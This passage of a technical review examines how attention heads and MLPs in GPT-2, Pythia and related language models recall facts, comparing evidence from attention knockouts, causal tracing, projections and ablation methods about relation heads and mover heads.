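| Relation tokens contribute ten times as much as the subject | Not measured; output favours "language" | Not measured; output favours languages such as "Arabic" |
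| Probe recovers the relation | Not tested | Not tested |
| Output supplies the relation | Its edge to MLP17 matters for "French"; no transplant | Part of the circuit for "French"; no transplant |

L14H13 has the clearer attention result, but its output fits the definition of Chughtai and colleagues less well. Their relation heads promote possible answers, whereas L14H13 promotes "language", which names the relation. It may also promote "French" and "Arabic" further down its list. L7H14 looks closer to their description because its output favours several languages. However, the rule measures what a head writes at the final position, and Yao and colleagues do not specify where L7H14 writes this output. If the output reaches L14H7 through the vector at "France", L7H14's contribution at the final position could be irrelevant.

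The words in the projected outputs suggest that a probe could recover the relation from either head, but one prompt is not enough to show this. A proper test would pair the same countries with several relations, such as language, capital and currency, and hold out some countries for testing. It would also vary the wording, because otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting the word "language" or "capital", which any head that copies from those tokens would pass on.

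An edge that survived the pruning shows that a head's output matters for "French", but not that it matters because it specifies the relation. The test of Todd and colleagues would be more informative. It would average L7H14's output over official-language prompts, insert that average while the model processes "The capital city of France is", and check whether "French" becomes more likely relative to "Paris". A small effect would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because function vectors combine at least ten heads, and Opiełka and colleagues found that most single heads have an effect close to zero. A large effect would show that L7H14 can supply the relation, though L14H7 might still play no part in it.

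### Whether a head keeps its role

A head's role can change during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the 1,024 attention heads of the open model OLMo-7B through 40 of its published training checkpoints and the final model. They tested ten relations, including official languages, with prompts such as "In France, the official language is". For each token they traced the prediction back through the network and kept the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold.

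They give a head the "relation-answer" role if its participation in producing a relation's answers averages above 0.1 over that relation's facts and it does not qualify for a broader role. For example, a head that takes part across all the tokens of the sentences counts as "general" instead. The head does not have to read the relation, so a mover head that brings "French" to the final position could qualify. This role is therefore not equivalent to any of the four tests above.

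The number of relation-answer heads rose from 8 at the first checkpoint to 78 in the final model, but few held the role permanently. From one checkpoint to the next, a relation-answer head kept its role 72% of the time, became a general head 11% of the time, became specific to individual facts 10% of the time, and dropped out of use 5% of the time. General heads kept their role 95% of the time, and heads specific to individual facts did so 48% of the time.

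Some of this turnover probably comes from the threshold. The official-language set has 14 facts. If each answer is a single token, a head that takes part in two of them averages 0.14 and gets the role, while a head that takes part in one averages 0.07 and does not. One fact can therefore make a head appear to switch. Hakimi and colleagues found the same overall trends with other reasonable thresholds, but some of the individual switches could still be borderline cases.

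GPT-2 medium's heads could do different things on different prompts, even though its weights have been fixed since 2019. In Pythia-410M, a group of heads opposed the right answer on one of Wang's digit rules and when the task was to name capitals, but supported it when the task was to give antonyms. Chughtai and colleagues define a relation head separately for each relation, and some of their heads, such as L13H31 in Pythia-2.8b, qualify for several. L7H14 appears in the circuits for both official languages and official currencies, but it would have to pass each test on both relations before one could say it plays the same role in each.

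## What makes an attention head a mover head

Yao and colleagues class L14H7 as a mover head, but other papers use the same name, or a similar one, for heads that do quite different jobs:

| Job | Prompt | Head attends to | Head writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the subject | "The capital of France is" | "France" | "France" |
| Extracting the answer | "The capital of France is" | "France" | "Paris" |
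| Copying a stated answer | A false claim that London is Poland's capital, then a question about Poland's capital | "London" | "London" |

A mover head's job determines what information from a relation head it could use. If it copies "France", it can do the same thing for every question, and a later component has to turn the name into the answer. To extract the answer itself, it needs information about the relation so that it can write "French" for one question and "Paris" for another.

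### Copying the subject's name

Lv and colleagues describe copying in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They made 225 prompts, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", by combining 15 countries with 15 wordings. They projected the residual stream at the final position onto the vocabulary after each layer. The country's name became prominent after layer 9, with a probability of up to 50%, and the capital overtook it after layer 10.

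To find which heads support the correct capital, Lv and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over the 225 prompts, which removes the identity of the country. They measured only the direct effect on the model's final vector. L9H8 and L10H0 gave the correct capital the most support. Both attend mainly to the country, and the more attention they give it, the further their output points along the unembedding vector of the country's name. The correlation is 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0, so Lv and colleagues conclude that these heads move the name to the final position.

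The capital overtakes the country at MLP10. Projected to the vocabulary, this MLP's own output gives both words a probability of zero, so it does not simply write "Paris". To see what it does, Lv and colleagues approximated each MLP's output as a weighted sum of its layer's head outputs and the incoming residual stream, plus a constant vector:

$$m^{\ell} \approx b^{\ell} + \sum_k w_k^{\ell}\, h^{\ell,k} + w_r^{\ell}\, x^{\ell-1}$$

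Here $h^{\ell,k}$ is the output of head $k$ in layer $\ell$, and the constant $b^{\ell}$ is the same for every country. When $b^{10}$ is projected onto the plane that contains the unembedding vectors of the country and the capital, its direction is close to that from the country to the capital (cosine similarity 0.946). Adding such a vector moves a residual stream that contains "France" towards "Paris" and one that contains "Italy" towards "Rome".

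However, directions within a plane can match closely by chance. For any one country, a random direction would match this closely about one time in ten. In GPT-2 medium, the best match in any layer is 0.661, at layer 15, and a random direction would match that well more than a quarter of the time. The evidence for this account of the MLP is therefore weaker in GPT-2 medium, the model that contains L14H7.

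### Extracting the answer

Geva and colleagues found that attention often delivers the answer itself. They took 1,209 prompts that the largest GPT-2 completes correctly and projected the combined output of each layer's heads at the final position to the vocabulary. If the top word was the one the model went on to predict, they counted an extraction event:

$$\arg\max\left(E\,a_N^{\ell}\right) = \text{the model's final prediction}$$

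$E$ is the embedding matrix and $a_N^{\ell}$ is the combined output at the final position $N$. At least one layer produced an extraction event for 68.2% of the prompts, with an average of about two layers per prompt. The share was 76.7% in GPT-J. MLP outputs met the same criterion for only 31.3% of the prompts in GPT-2.

The often-quoted estimate that attention extracts the answer in about 70% of predictions comes from these figures, but they do not count mover heads. One head in a layer might promote languages while another promotes words about France, and their sum could favour "French" even if neither head's output did. The criterion also misses a head that promotes the right answer if other heads in the layer promote something else more strongly.

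Geva and colleagues found that the answer's average rank at the subject's position was 999.5 in a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the heads were not just copying the top word there. Attention moved the answer up by roughly a thousand places. Extraction still depends on processing at that position in earlier layers. When they gave later attention layers the subject's vector from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

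Some heads have the link between subject and answer in their weights. For each head, Geva and colleagues calculated how strongly attending to one token would promote every other token:

$$G = E\,W_V W_O\,E^{\top}$$

Each row of $G$ belongs to a token the head might read and each column to a token it might promote. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events and 39.3% of GPT-J's, at least one head's $G$ had the answer among the ten highest entries in the row for one of the subject's tokens. The calculation is only an approximation because it uses raw token embeddings, whereas a real head reads vectors that many earlier layers have changed. It could easily miss mappings that work only on those changed vectors.

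One of the GPT-2 heads that most often extracted answers has weights that link "Korea" to "Seoul", "Haiti" to "Haitian" and "Israel" to "Hebrew". These are a capital, a nationality and a language, so the weights alone don't restrict the head to one relation. Its output could still depend on the question, because earlier layers may have changed the vector it reads.

L9H8 in GPT-2 small both copies and extracts. When Lv and colleagues applied its value and output matrices to the vector at the country's position, correct capitals appeared among the top five words. Some capitals appeared even when they used the country's raw embedding. L10H0 has no such mapping in its weights, and it is also active on prompts about which company developed a product, while L9H8 is not. So L9H8, one of the two heads that Lv and colleagues call mover heads, seems to be specific to countries and already does part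 of the conversion that they attribute mainly to MLP10.

### Copying an answer from the prompt

Some prompts contain the word the model should produce, or one it might wrongly produce. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts in which such a word conflicts with a memorised fact. For example, they told the model that the capital of Poland is London, then asked it for the capital of Poland. The model could repeat "London" or recall "Warsaw".

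In Pythia-1.4b, the difference between each head's direct contributions to the logits of the memorised capital and the city stated in the prompt identified L15H7 as a memory head, which favours the memorised capital, and L19H14 as an in-context head, which favours the stated city. Multiplying L15H7's values by –0.7 made the model give the stated city in 88% of about 63,000 prompts and the memorised one in 4%. Adjusting the in-context head had less effect. A negative factor reverses a head's output, which is a stronger intervention than removing the head. The L15H7 result therefore shows that one head can control the outcome, but the size of the effect does not measure the head's normal contribution.

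The difference between two logits does not alone establish that a head copies anything, because a head that lowers the logit for "Warsaw" can get the same score as one that raises the logit for "London". Name mover heads are a clearer case of copying. They attend to a person's name earlier in a sentence and write it again at the end.

L14H7 cannot be copying the answer from the France prompt, because "French" does not appear in it. It could copy the answer from a prompt with worked examples if one of them contained the right language. Any test of L14H7's role should therefore keep the answer out of the prompt.

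### Subject heads and mixed heads

Chughtai and colleagues identified subject heads, which draw their support for the answer mainly from the subject tokens. These heads often supply facts irrelevant to the question, and Chughtai and colleagues describe the heads as misfiring. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head in Pythia-2.8b still strongly promotes "basketball". One such head, L22H17, attends heavily to Michael Jordan whatever the question and less to athletes who play other sports.

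If L14H7 works like L22H17, it writes "French" regardless of the question and doesn't need a signal from L7H14. Its attention to "France" and its output on one prompt are not enough to rule this out.

The question changes how some subject heads attend. L17H2, for example, attends more to the subject when the expected answer is a country or a city. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such heads, all involved in facts about countries, and judged the mechanism relatively unimportant in their examples. These heads are still relevant to L14H7, which also reads a country's name.

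Mixed heads complicate the classification because they draw on both the subject and the relation. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, L22H15 adds 1.43 to the logit of "basketball", with 0.40 coming from his name and 1.03 from the relation tokens. Its total output alone could give the false impression that it extracted the sport from the name. Mixed heads account for about 27% of the support for the correct answer across the prompts studied, compared with 18% for subject heads, 24% for relation heads and 30% for MLPs. These percentages exclude several components that reduce support for the answer.

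### Does L14H7 copy or extract?

Yao and colleagues inferred that L14H7 extracts the answer, partly because "France" stays unlikely at the final position. If the head were only copying the country's name, "France" would probably become a likely next word there, as it does in GPT-2 small.

For questions about capitals, however, Lv and colleagues found the pattern that copying predicts in GPT-2 medium. The country was more probable than the capital at the final position until layer 15. The two results are compatible because they concern different relations and wordings. The model might extract languages but copy the country's name when it needs a capital, perhaps using different heads. But the result for capitals makes it harder to treat extraction as this model's general method.

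A low probability for "France" is weak evidence against copying because a word's probability also depends on its competitors. When Lv and colleagues changed their prompts for GPT-2 small to the form "France's capital is", the name-copying heads L9H8 and L10H0 remained important. But the country's probability after layer 9 fell from as much as 50% to about 5%, and "located" became the most likely word.

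A projection can also miss information altogether. In GPT-2 small, the projected output of MLP10 appears to contain nothing about the country or the capital, yet adding that output moves the capital ahead of the country. For this reason, Lv and colleagues advise caution in projecting the outputs of heads and MLPs.

The word "French" in L14H7's output is ambiguous because it names both a language and a nationality, and it is also closely related to "France". In Pythia-2.8b, the mixed head L23H22 helps answer which country the Eiffel Tower is in. The part of its output that comes from the subject adds 1.23 to the logit of "French", 1.18 to "France" and 1.08 to "Paris", so "French" leads slightly even though the question asks for a country. L14H7 might similarly promote several words connected with France, with "French" slightly ahead.

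Brazil would make a better test than France because the country's name, its nationality word and its language are all different. An output that favours "Brazil" would suggest copying, one that favours "Brazilian" would suggest a link to nationality, and one that favours "Portuguese" would suggest that the head extracts the language. Repeating the test with questions about capitals and currencies would show whether the output follows the question. The test would still rely on projection.

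To test whether the model uses L14H7's output as the projection suggests, an experimenter could insert the head's output for Brazil into the run for France, hold the outputs of later components fixed, and measure the head's direct effect on the final prediction. If later components could respond, the answer "Portuguese" would not show that L14H7 had extracted the language, because the head might have copied only "Brazil" and a later MLP might have turned that into "Portuguese". Yao and colleagues' circuit has a direct edge from L14H7 to the output, which favours extraction, though the edge's effect may be very small.

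### The answer depends on the step

Whether a head delivers the answer also depends on where the experimenter thinks the question ends. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two-step questions with GPT-2 Large. One example asks for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship. The model has to get from Santos to Portugal, the intermediate entity, and then to Portugal's president.

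In 100 cases, researchers compared an original prompt with a corrupted one that named a different subject. In the corrupted run, they restored components to their original values one at a time. For each attention head, they measured how far this brought back the model's preference for the original intermediate entity and, separately, for the original final answer. Many heads restored both, but those that mainly restored the intermediate entity tended to lie in earlier layers than those that mainly restored the final answer.

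"Portugal" is the answer to a question about Santos's citizenship, but only an intermediate step in answering a question about the head of state. A head that supplies "Portugal" could therefore count as extracting the answer to the first question but as passing on a subject for the second. The same ambiguity arises in GPT-2 small, even though "The capital of France is" seems to need only one step. L10H0 clearly supplies "France" when the experimenter measures support for that word, but much of the support for "Paris" seems to come later, from MLP10.

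The order of the heads does not prove that the earlier ones pass "Portugal" to the later ones. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on the intermediate entity with a prompt that asked only for the first step, and the effect on the final answer with the full question. A head that supplies "Portugal" when that is the whole answer might do something different in the longer prompt. The test also did not require a head to attend to the subject, so some of these heads may not be mover heads.

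### What directs a mover head

Lv and colleagues tried to trace which earlier heads influence the queries and keys of the mover heads in GPT-2 small. They found the influence scattered over many heads, each with a minimal effect. They suggest that several pathways jointly convey what the task is, and that when an experimenter disrupts one, another can compensate. They report this briefly as a limitation, without figures.

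One possible contributor is L7H8, which attends to "capital" and becomes more influential in prompts such as "France's capital is". Lv and colleagues think it may help represent the task, but they did not pursue this. Yao and colleagues report that one earlier head, L7H14, dominates L14H7's input in GPT-2 medium. If so, its influence is more concentrated than any Lv and colleagues found in the smaller model. This is possible because the models and relations differ, but the pruning may also have exaggerated L7H14's share.

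## Ways relation information could affect the answer

Information about the relation could reach L14H7 from L7H14, from elsewhere or not at all, since other components can also make the answer fit the question. At least five structures would produce "French" after "The official language of France is":

| Structure | What L7H14 does | What leads to "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Query route | Writes to the final position | L14H7's query changes, so the head attends more to "France" |
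| Value route | Writes to the position of "France" | L14H7 copies different content from "France" |
| Separate addition | Raises the scores of all languages | L14H7 raises the scores of words connected with France, and "French" gets both increases |
| Combination in an MLP | Writes information about languages to the final position | A later MLP responds to the language and France together |
| Separate reading | Responds to the relation, but L14H7 does not use its output | L14H7 gets the relation from the prompt or from other heads |

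L7H14 influences L14H7 only on the query route and the value route. If the two heads add to the answer separately, or if an MLP combines their outputs, L7H14 affects the answer but not L14H7. If the two heads read the relation separately, their outputs would still change together from prompt to prompt, and an observer could easily mistake this for L7H14 influencing L14H7.

A model can use several of these structures at once. L7H14 might raise the scores of all languages and also change L14H7's query. In a structure similar to the value route, L7H14 changes the key at "France", which makes L14H7 attend more to that position.

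### Two subjects and two relations

One way to find out whether the subject and the relation act independently is to compare four prompts, which ask for the official language and the capital of France and of Brazil. If $z(s, r)$ is the logit of "French" for subject $s$ and relation $r$, the interaction is

$$I = [z(\text{France}, \text{language}) - z(\text{France}, \text{capital})] - [z(\text{Brazil}, \text{language}) - z(\text{Brazil}, \text{capital})]$$

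It measures how much more the question matters to "French" when the subject is France than when it is Brazil.

In a made-up example, an attention weight of 1 on "France" would add 5 to the logit of "French", and the same weight on "Brazil" would add nothing to it. Under separate addition, the mover head always gives the subject a weight of 0.8, and the relation head adds 2 to the logit of every language when the question is about languages. On the query route, the relation head adds nothing to any word's logit, but it raises the mover head's weight on the subject from 0.1 to 0.8.

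| Prompt | "French" under separate addition | "French" on the query route |
|---|---|---|
| France, language | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 |
| France, capital | 4 | 0.5 |
| Brazil, language | 2 | 0 |
| Brazil, capital | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 3.5 |

The interaction separates these two cases, but an interaction of 3.5 could also arise without the query route. On the value route, the same four scores would result if the attention weight stayed at 0.8 while the value at "France" was worth 5 in the language prompt and 0.625 in the capital prompt. A mover head that always adds 0.5 for France would also produce these scores if a later MLP added another 3.5 when the residual stream contained both France and a language question.

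Separate reading can also produce the same scores if another head raises the mover head's attention. Changing "official language" to "capital" changes every component that responds to those words, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

The measured interaction also depends on the choice of scale. Suppose "French" has a single competitor, with a fixed logit of 5. The scores under separate addition then become probabilities of 73%, 27%, 5% and 1%. Changing the question changes the probability by 46 percentage points for France and 4 for Brazil, so the interaction is 42 points, even though the two heads' contributions to the logit are additive. The final layer normalisation can create a similar distortion in the logits themselves, because it divides every component's contribution by the size of the whole vector.

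An interaction of zero also does not rule out influence. The relation head could strengthen the mover head's attention while a later component cancels the gain.

### Blocking attention from the final position

The best-known evidence on how the relation reaches the answer comes from attention knockout experiments by Geva and colleagues, who blocked attention from the final position to chosen tokens. They used prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. They blocked attention in a window of neighbouring layers and slid the window through the model. The window covered nine of the 48 layers in the largest GPT-2 and five of the 28 in GPT-J. For each window, they measured the relative change in the probability of the answer, so a 60% fall would lower a probability of 50% to 20%.

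The falls reached 60% for the subject and 35% to 45% for the other tokens. The falls for the other tokens peaked in earlier layers, and this order held for windows of 5 to 21 layers. But with a window of one layer, blocking the relation in GPT-2 made no significant difference. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may process the relation over several layers. Processing over several layers fits poorly with a single head carrying the whole signal, although GPT-2 medium may differ from the larger GPT-2 model.

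Part of the measured drop in the answer's probability has little to do with facts, because blocking the final position's attention to the first token lowers that probability considerably, whatever the token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking attention to the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking attention to the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to under 5%. The subject and relation effects still peaked at different layers.

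Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that information may have leaked between positions before the blocked layers. They blocked several layers at a time to reduce this, and point out that if blocking an edge hurts the prediction, that edge is critical even if some information leaked past it.

That is a fair defence of the claim that the edges matter, but it does not show what information passed along them. In the France prompt, the relation words come first, so an early head could copy "language" to the position of "France". Blocking the relation words would then leave that copy available, while blocking "France" would remove information about both the country and the relation.

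They also repeated their count of extraction events, in which a layer's combined attention output ranks the model's final prediction first. In GPT-2, the share of prompts with at least one extraction event fell from 68.2% to 31.5% when the final position could not attend to the non-subject tokens, and to 30.2% when it could not attend to the subject.

The relation therefore affects what the attention layers write. But the count adds up all the heads in a layer, so the fall could come entirely from relation heads no longer promoting languages. The share was still 44.4% when the final position could attend only to itself and the subject's last token.

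### Why the order does not establish influence

Geva and colleagues conclude that the final position first receives the relation and then uses it to query the subject. Applied to a pair of heads such as L7H14 and L14H7, this conclusion requires four premises:

1. The relation reaches the final position through attention, and the answer depends on it.
2. It arrives there before the information about the subject.
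3. The heads that read the subject respond to the relation information already there.
4. A particular relation head supplied that information.

The knockouts support the premise that the relation reaches the final position and affects the answer, subject to the reservations about the first token and leakage. They also support the premise about order, at least on average over many prompts.

A similar order appears in a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) projected its residual stream at the final position to the vocabulary, using facts in six languages. At layer 16, the relation word, such as "religion", ranked first for only 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of non-English prompts. Correct English answers became more common from layer 15 and peaked at layer 21, so the two stages overlap.

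The argument fails at the premise that later heads respond to the relation. A head's output remains in the residual stream whether or not a later head uses it. Suppose, as in the example of separate addition, that a head in layer 7 adds 2 to the score of every language and a head in layer 14 adds 4 to the score of "French". Blocking the relation in early layers would hurt the answer, as would blocking the subject in later layers. The experiment would show the relation arriving before the subject, even though neither head influences the other.

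The results of Lu and colleagues also do not establish whether the relation word helps to retrieve the answer. English prompts had higher rates of both the relation word and the correct answer. Adding five worked examples to non-English prompts raised both rates, and so did a vector derived from such examples. These results would fit a causal role for the relation word. But a model that understands a prompt better might also identify the relation and retrieve the answer better for independent reasons, and the examples and the vector could each act on the two stages separately.

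The knockouts cannot single out a particular head, because a window of nine layers in GPT-2 contains 225 heads.

If the relation reached the final position only after the mover heads had read the subject, it could not have changed their queries. The order seen in the knockouts does not rule out the query route, but it does not show that the model uses it either.

### Evidence for separate addition

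Chughtai and colleagues argue that models recall facts mainly by adding up independent contributions, none of which is enough alone. They illustrate this with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It could add 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, add another 1 if it is divisible by 3, and give "false" a constant score of 1.5. "True" then scores higher only when both conditions hold, although neither check uses the other's result.

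To measure how much each group of components adds, they removed its direct path to the logits and left the inputs of all later components as they were. The table gives the resulting increase in loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability:

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
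| Country of a landmark | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Sport of an athlete | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |

Every group of heads contributes directly to the logits, so separate addition occurs in Pythia-2.8b. But the experiment cannot rule out other mechanisms. If a relation head also changed a subject head's query, cutting the relation head's direct path to the logits would leave that effect in place.

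Their patching experiment has a similar limit. They paired prompts that had the same relation but different subjects, such as two prompts asking which sport an athlete plays, and copied the outputs of the top five relation heads from one prompt into the other. On average, the model did no worse on the sports prompts. On prompts asking which country a landmark is in, the log-probability of the correct answer did not fall, but its lead over the other prompt's answer shrank slightly.

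This is good evidence that the relation heads do not depend much on the subject, but not that later heads ignore the relation heads. Both prompts ask about a sport, so the copied outputs still contain the information that the answer is a sport. A subject head that relied on this information would still receive it, so it would not change. Testing whether subject heads depend on the relation heads requires copying outputs from a prompt with a different relation.

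The relation affects a few subject heads, such as L17H2, by changing their attention. When Chughtai and colleagues varied the question but kept Michael Jordan as the subject, they also found heads whose attention to his name changed in ways they mostly could not interpret.

In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) reached a similar additive account by a different method. They trained a second model to take a head's output and generate texts that would produce nearly the same output. The content those texts share indicates what the output encodes. For instance, if each text mentions a different person from Prague, the output probably encodes a link to that city but not the person's name.

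Huang and colleagues studied 25 heads in the upper half of GPT-2 XL, a model in which Geva and colleagues had found that relation information reaches the final position before subject information. Six heads almost always encoded only the relation, and five encoded only something about the subject. What the other heads encoded varied from prompt to prompt. When heads encoded subject information, it was usually the subject's most prominent attribute, whatever the question. For example, on a prompt about who owned a product, one head encoded that the product had to do with audio. They found no reliable evidence that the relation determined which attribute a head retrieved.

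The six relation-only heads lie in layers 24 to 33 and the five subject-only heads in layers 29 to 37. The relation heads tend to come earlier, even among heads that show no sign of passing the relation to one another. Huang and colleagues suggest that the extraction events described by Geva and colleagues could also come from adding up the outputs of the heads in a layer. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from 25 heads and say that the relation might still act through queries elsewhere in the model.

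Their method would also have trouble detecting one version of the query route. They compared outputs by angle, which ignores length. If the relation raised a head's weight on "France" from 0.1 to 0.8, and the rest of its attention went to an idle position, the output would become about eight times as long but point in almost the same direction. They also trained the second model only on texts where a head gave the first token a weight below 0.6. If the wrong question switches a head off, the training data would rarely include that head's output for that question.

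Experiments on editing facts offer less direct evidence. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) tested whether ROME edits at the subject's position affected other facts about the same subject. In GPT-2 XL, the original answer to an unrelated question remained more likely than the newly inserted answer in only 41% of cases. After an edit that made Lionel Messi a native speaker of Chinese, the model also named Shanghai Shenhua as his club.

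The answer is still a football club, but one connected with China. Separate addition would explain this if the relation favours clubs and the altered subject favours things connected with China. The other structures could also explain it. The edit may have changed many attributes at Messi's position, and a head directed by the question could have retrieved the altered club from there.

### MLPs at the final position

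Liu and colleagues looked for the relation's effect with causal tracing. They added random noise to the embeddings of the relation tokens, which made the correct answer less likely. Then they restored the original output of one component at one position and measured how much of the probability came back. They averaged this over 1,000 facts and all layers:

| Position restored | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2 7B |
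|---|---|---|---|
| Relation words before the subject | 0.03 points | 0.03 points | 0.01 points |
| Last token of the subject | 0.04 points | 0.04 points | 0.01 points |
| Last token of the prompt | 2.23 points | 3.15 points | 0.06 points |

The effect is concentrated at the final position, though it is very small in Llama-2. This does not rule out the value route, which requires relation information at the subject. When the relation follows the subject, the noise cannot reach the subject's position, so restoring that position changes nothing, and any such prompts pull the average towards zero. The method would also miss a signal spread over several components, because it restores only one at a time. The comparison favours the final position too, since its components can add directly to the answer.

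At the final position of GPT-2 XL, MLPs had a noticeable effect from the early layers to the middle-to-late ones. Liu and colleagues projected the residual stream at this position to the vocabulary and measured what share of the top 50 words were possible answers to the question. This share rose until layer 36, and cancelling MLP outputs lowered it much more than cancelling attention outputs did. The MLPs must have used information that attention heads had moved to this position, since an MLP cannot read other positions.

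From this they conclude that the model extracts the right answer from the possible answers it has built up. They support this with a correlation of 0.97 across layers between the share of possible answers and the rank of the correct one. The correlation adds little evidence, because two quantities that both rise through the network would correlate strongly even if neither affected the other.

MLPs could also raise the possible answers to a relation without combining the relation with the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found that the summed output of the MLPs in Pythia-2.8b raises many possible answers without favouring the correct one, and varies little with the subject. An MLP that responded to "France" and "language" together should favour "French" over "Arabic". The MLPs instead seem to raise answers that fit the relation, separately from the subject, as relation heads do. Chughtai and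 colleagues suggest that the MLPs may use the outputs of relation heads or use relation information directly, but they did not test which. Summing over all layers could also hide a single MLP that combines the relation with the subject.

Yao and colleagues propose that MLP17 combines "language" with "French", and this therefore needs evidence about that layer itself. In GPT-2 small, the MLP that Lv and colleagues describe adds much the same vector for every country. If that is all it does, it too adds to the logits without any interaction between country and question.

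The roles of heads and MLPs may also vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied causal tracing to 17 models, this time with noise on the subject. Restoring early MLPs at the subject's last token had the largest effect in GPT and LLaMA models, while restoring early attention layers had the largest effect in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

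In one check, however, replacing the outputs of those attention layers with corrupted ones had only a minimal effect. Choe and colleagues argue that this intervention did not suppress attention enough, and report that setting the outputs to zero confirmed that the layers were important. They did not vary the relation, so their results don't favour any of the five structures, but the results are a reason not to assume that a route found in GPT-2 medium exists in other model families.

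### Several heads can read the same relation

Any head in a later layer can attend to the words "official language", and these words seem to need little processing. Geva and colleagues gave GPT-2's later attention layers early-stage vectors for the non-subject tokens. Extraction events occurred for about 5% of prompts with raw embeddings and 59% with vectors from the first layer, compared with 68% normally.

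L14H7 could therefore obtain the relation without L7H14 in two ways. It could attend to both "language" and "France", as the mixed heads in Pythia-2.8b do, or another head in the first 14 layers could bring the relation to the final position and change L14H7's query. Either way, L7H14 and L14H7 would both respond when the question changes from language to capital, but removing L7H14 would not change L14H7. These alternatives are plausible given the scattered influences that Lv and colleagues found on the mover heads of GPT-2 small.

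### How word order narrows the possibilities

The causal mask can rule out the value route without intervening on any head. The prompts "Fact: France has the official language of" and "Fact: France has the capital city of" are identical up to "France", and the vector at "France" cannot depend on anything that follows. At each layer, its keys and values are therefore the same in both runs. The prompts start with "Fact:", which Chughtai and colleagues also used, so that "France" does not attract attention just for being the first token.

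If L14H7 attends to "France" more in the language prompt, either its query or the keys elsewhere in the prompt must be different. Attention weights add up to one, so a relation word whose key strongly matches the query takes weight away from "France" even if the query stays the same.

This order also limits what a mover head can do. When the subject is a single token, the head's contribution from that token is a fixed vector multiplied by the attention weight. Suppose the vector for "France" adds 5 to the score for "French" and 3 to the score for "Paris" at a weight of 1. At a weight of 0.8 it adds 4 and 2.4, and at 0.1 it adds 0.5 and 0.3. Whatever the question, the head's contribution from "France" raises "French" more than "Paris".

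A change in the query can strengthen or weaken the head's output, but it can't make the head extract the capital instead of the language. To answer with the capital, the model needs another head that writes "Paris" in response to questions about capitals, or other components that raise the scores of cities. If the subject has several tokens, the query can also change what the head extracts a little by shifting its attention from one token to another.

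When the relation comes first, the vector at "France" can differ between questions, so a single head could extract the language for one and the capital for the other. There is some evidence that models move information in the opposite direction, from subject to relation. In Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found that head L26H6 favours "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation words, which followed the name. When they blocked attention from the relation words to the name, the head no longer favoured the right sport. An earlier head had evidently brought information about the athlete to the relation words.

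Geva and colleagues split their prompts by whether the subject or the relation came first, and found that subject information reached the final position in the same range of layers for both orders. Blocking the relation did more damage when it came first. They attribute this to the importance of the first token, which in those prompts belongs to the relation, rather than to a difference in mechanism.

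Yao and colleagues' prompt, "The official language of France is", puts the relation first, so all five structures remain possible. If L14H7's output from "France" changed from "French" to "Paris" when the question changed in such prompts, the head's query alone could not explain the change, and the content at "France" would have to differ as well.

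## What ablation can show

The simplest way to test L7H14 is ablation, which means replacing the head's output, rerunning the model and recording what changes. The result depends heavily on what replaces the output.

### Choosing a replacement

| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What happens if the head adds nothing? |
| Mean | The head's average output over a set of prompts | What happens if the head loses whatever varies between those prompts? |
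| Resample | Its output on another prompt, drawn at random | What happens if the head responds to a different prompt? |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched prompt, such as one about France's capital | What happens if the head responds to a different relation? |
| Optimal | The fixed vector that does the least damage | How well could the model do without this head's information about the prompt? |

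Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the optimal version. They want the replacement to contain no information about the current prompt and otherwise to do as little harm as possible. For a head $h$ and prompts $X$, they choose

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(X \mid \mathrm{do}(h = a)),\ \mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered model's predictions are from those of the intact model. They approximate $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean. In principle, zero, mean and resample ablation can't do less damage than this. Zero and the mean are each a single fixed vector, and resampling averages over many fixed vectors, none of which can beat the best one.

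Replacing a head's output can hurt the model's performance by deleting information it needs, but also by inserting misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The inserted value might make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. Optimal ablation also deletes all of the head's information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any extra loss under zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing.

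They compared the methods in GPT-2 small, on prompts that contain two names and require the model to supply the one that is not repeated. For the median head or MLP, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resample ablation and 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation. By their account, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the inserted value.

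But a gentle replacement may leave in place the information that the experimenter wants to remove. Suppose a relation head adds 3 to the logit of "French" on every official-language prompt and 1 on every capital prompt. Here is how different ablations would affect the prompt about France's language:

| Replacement | Head now adds | Change in the logit of "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | –3 |
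| Output on a capital prompt | 1 | –2 |
| Mean over equal numbers of language and capital prompts | 2 | –1 |
| Mean over language prompts | 3 | 0 |
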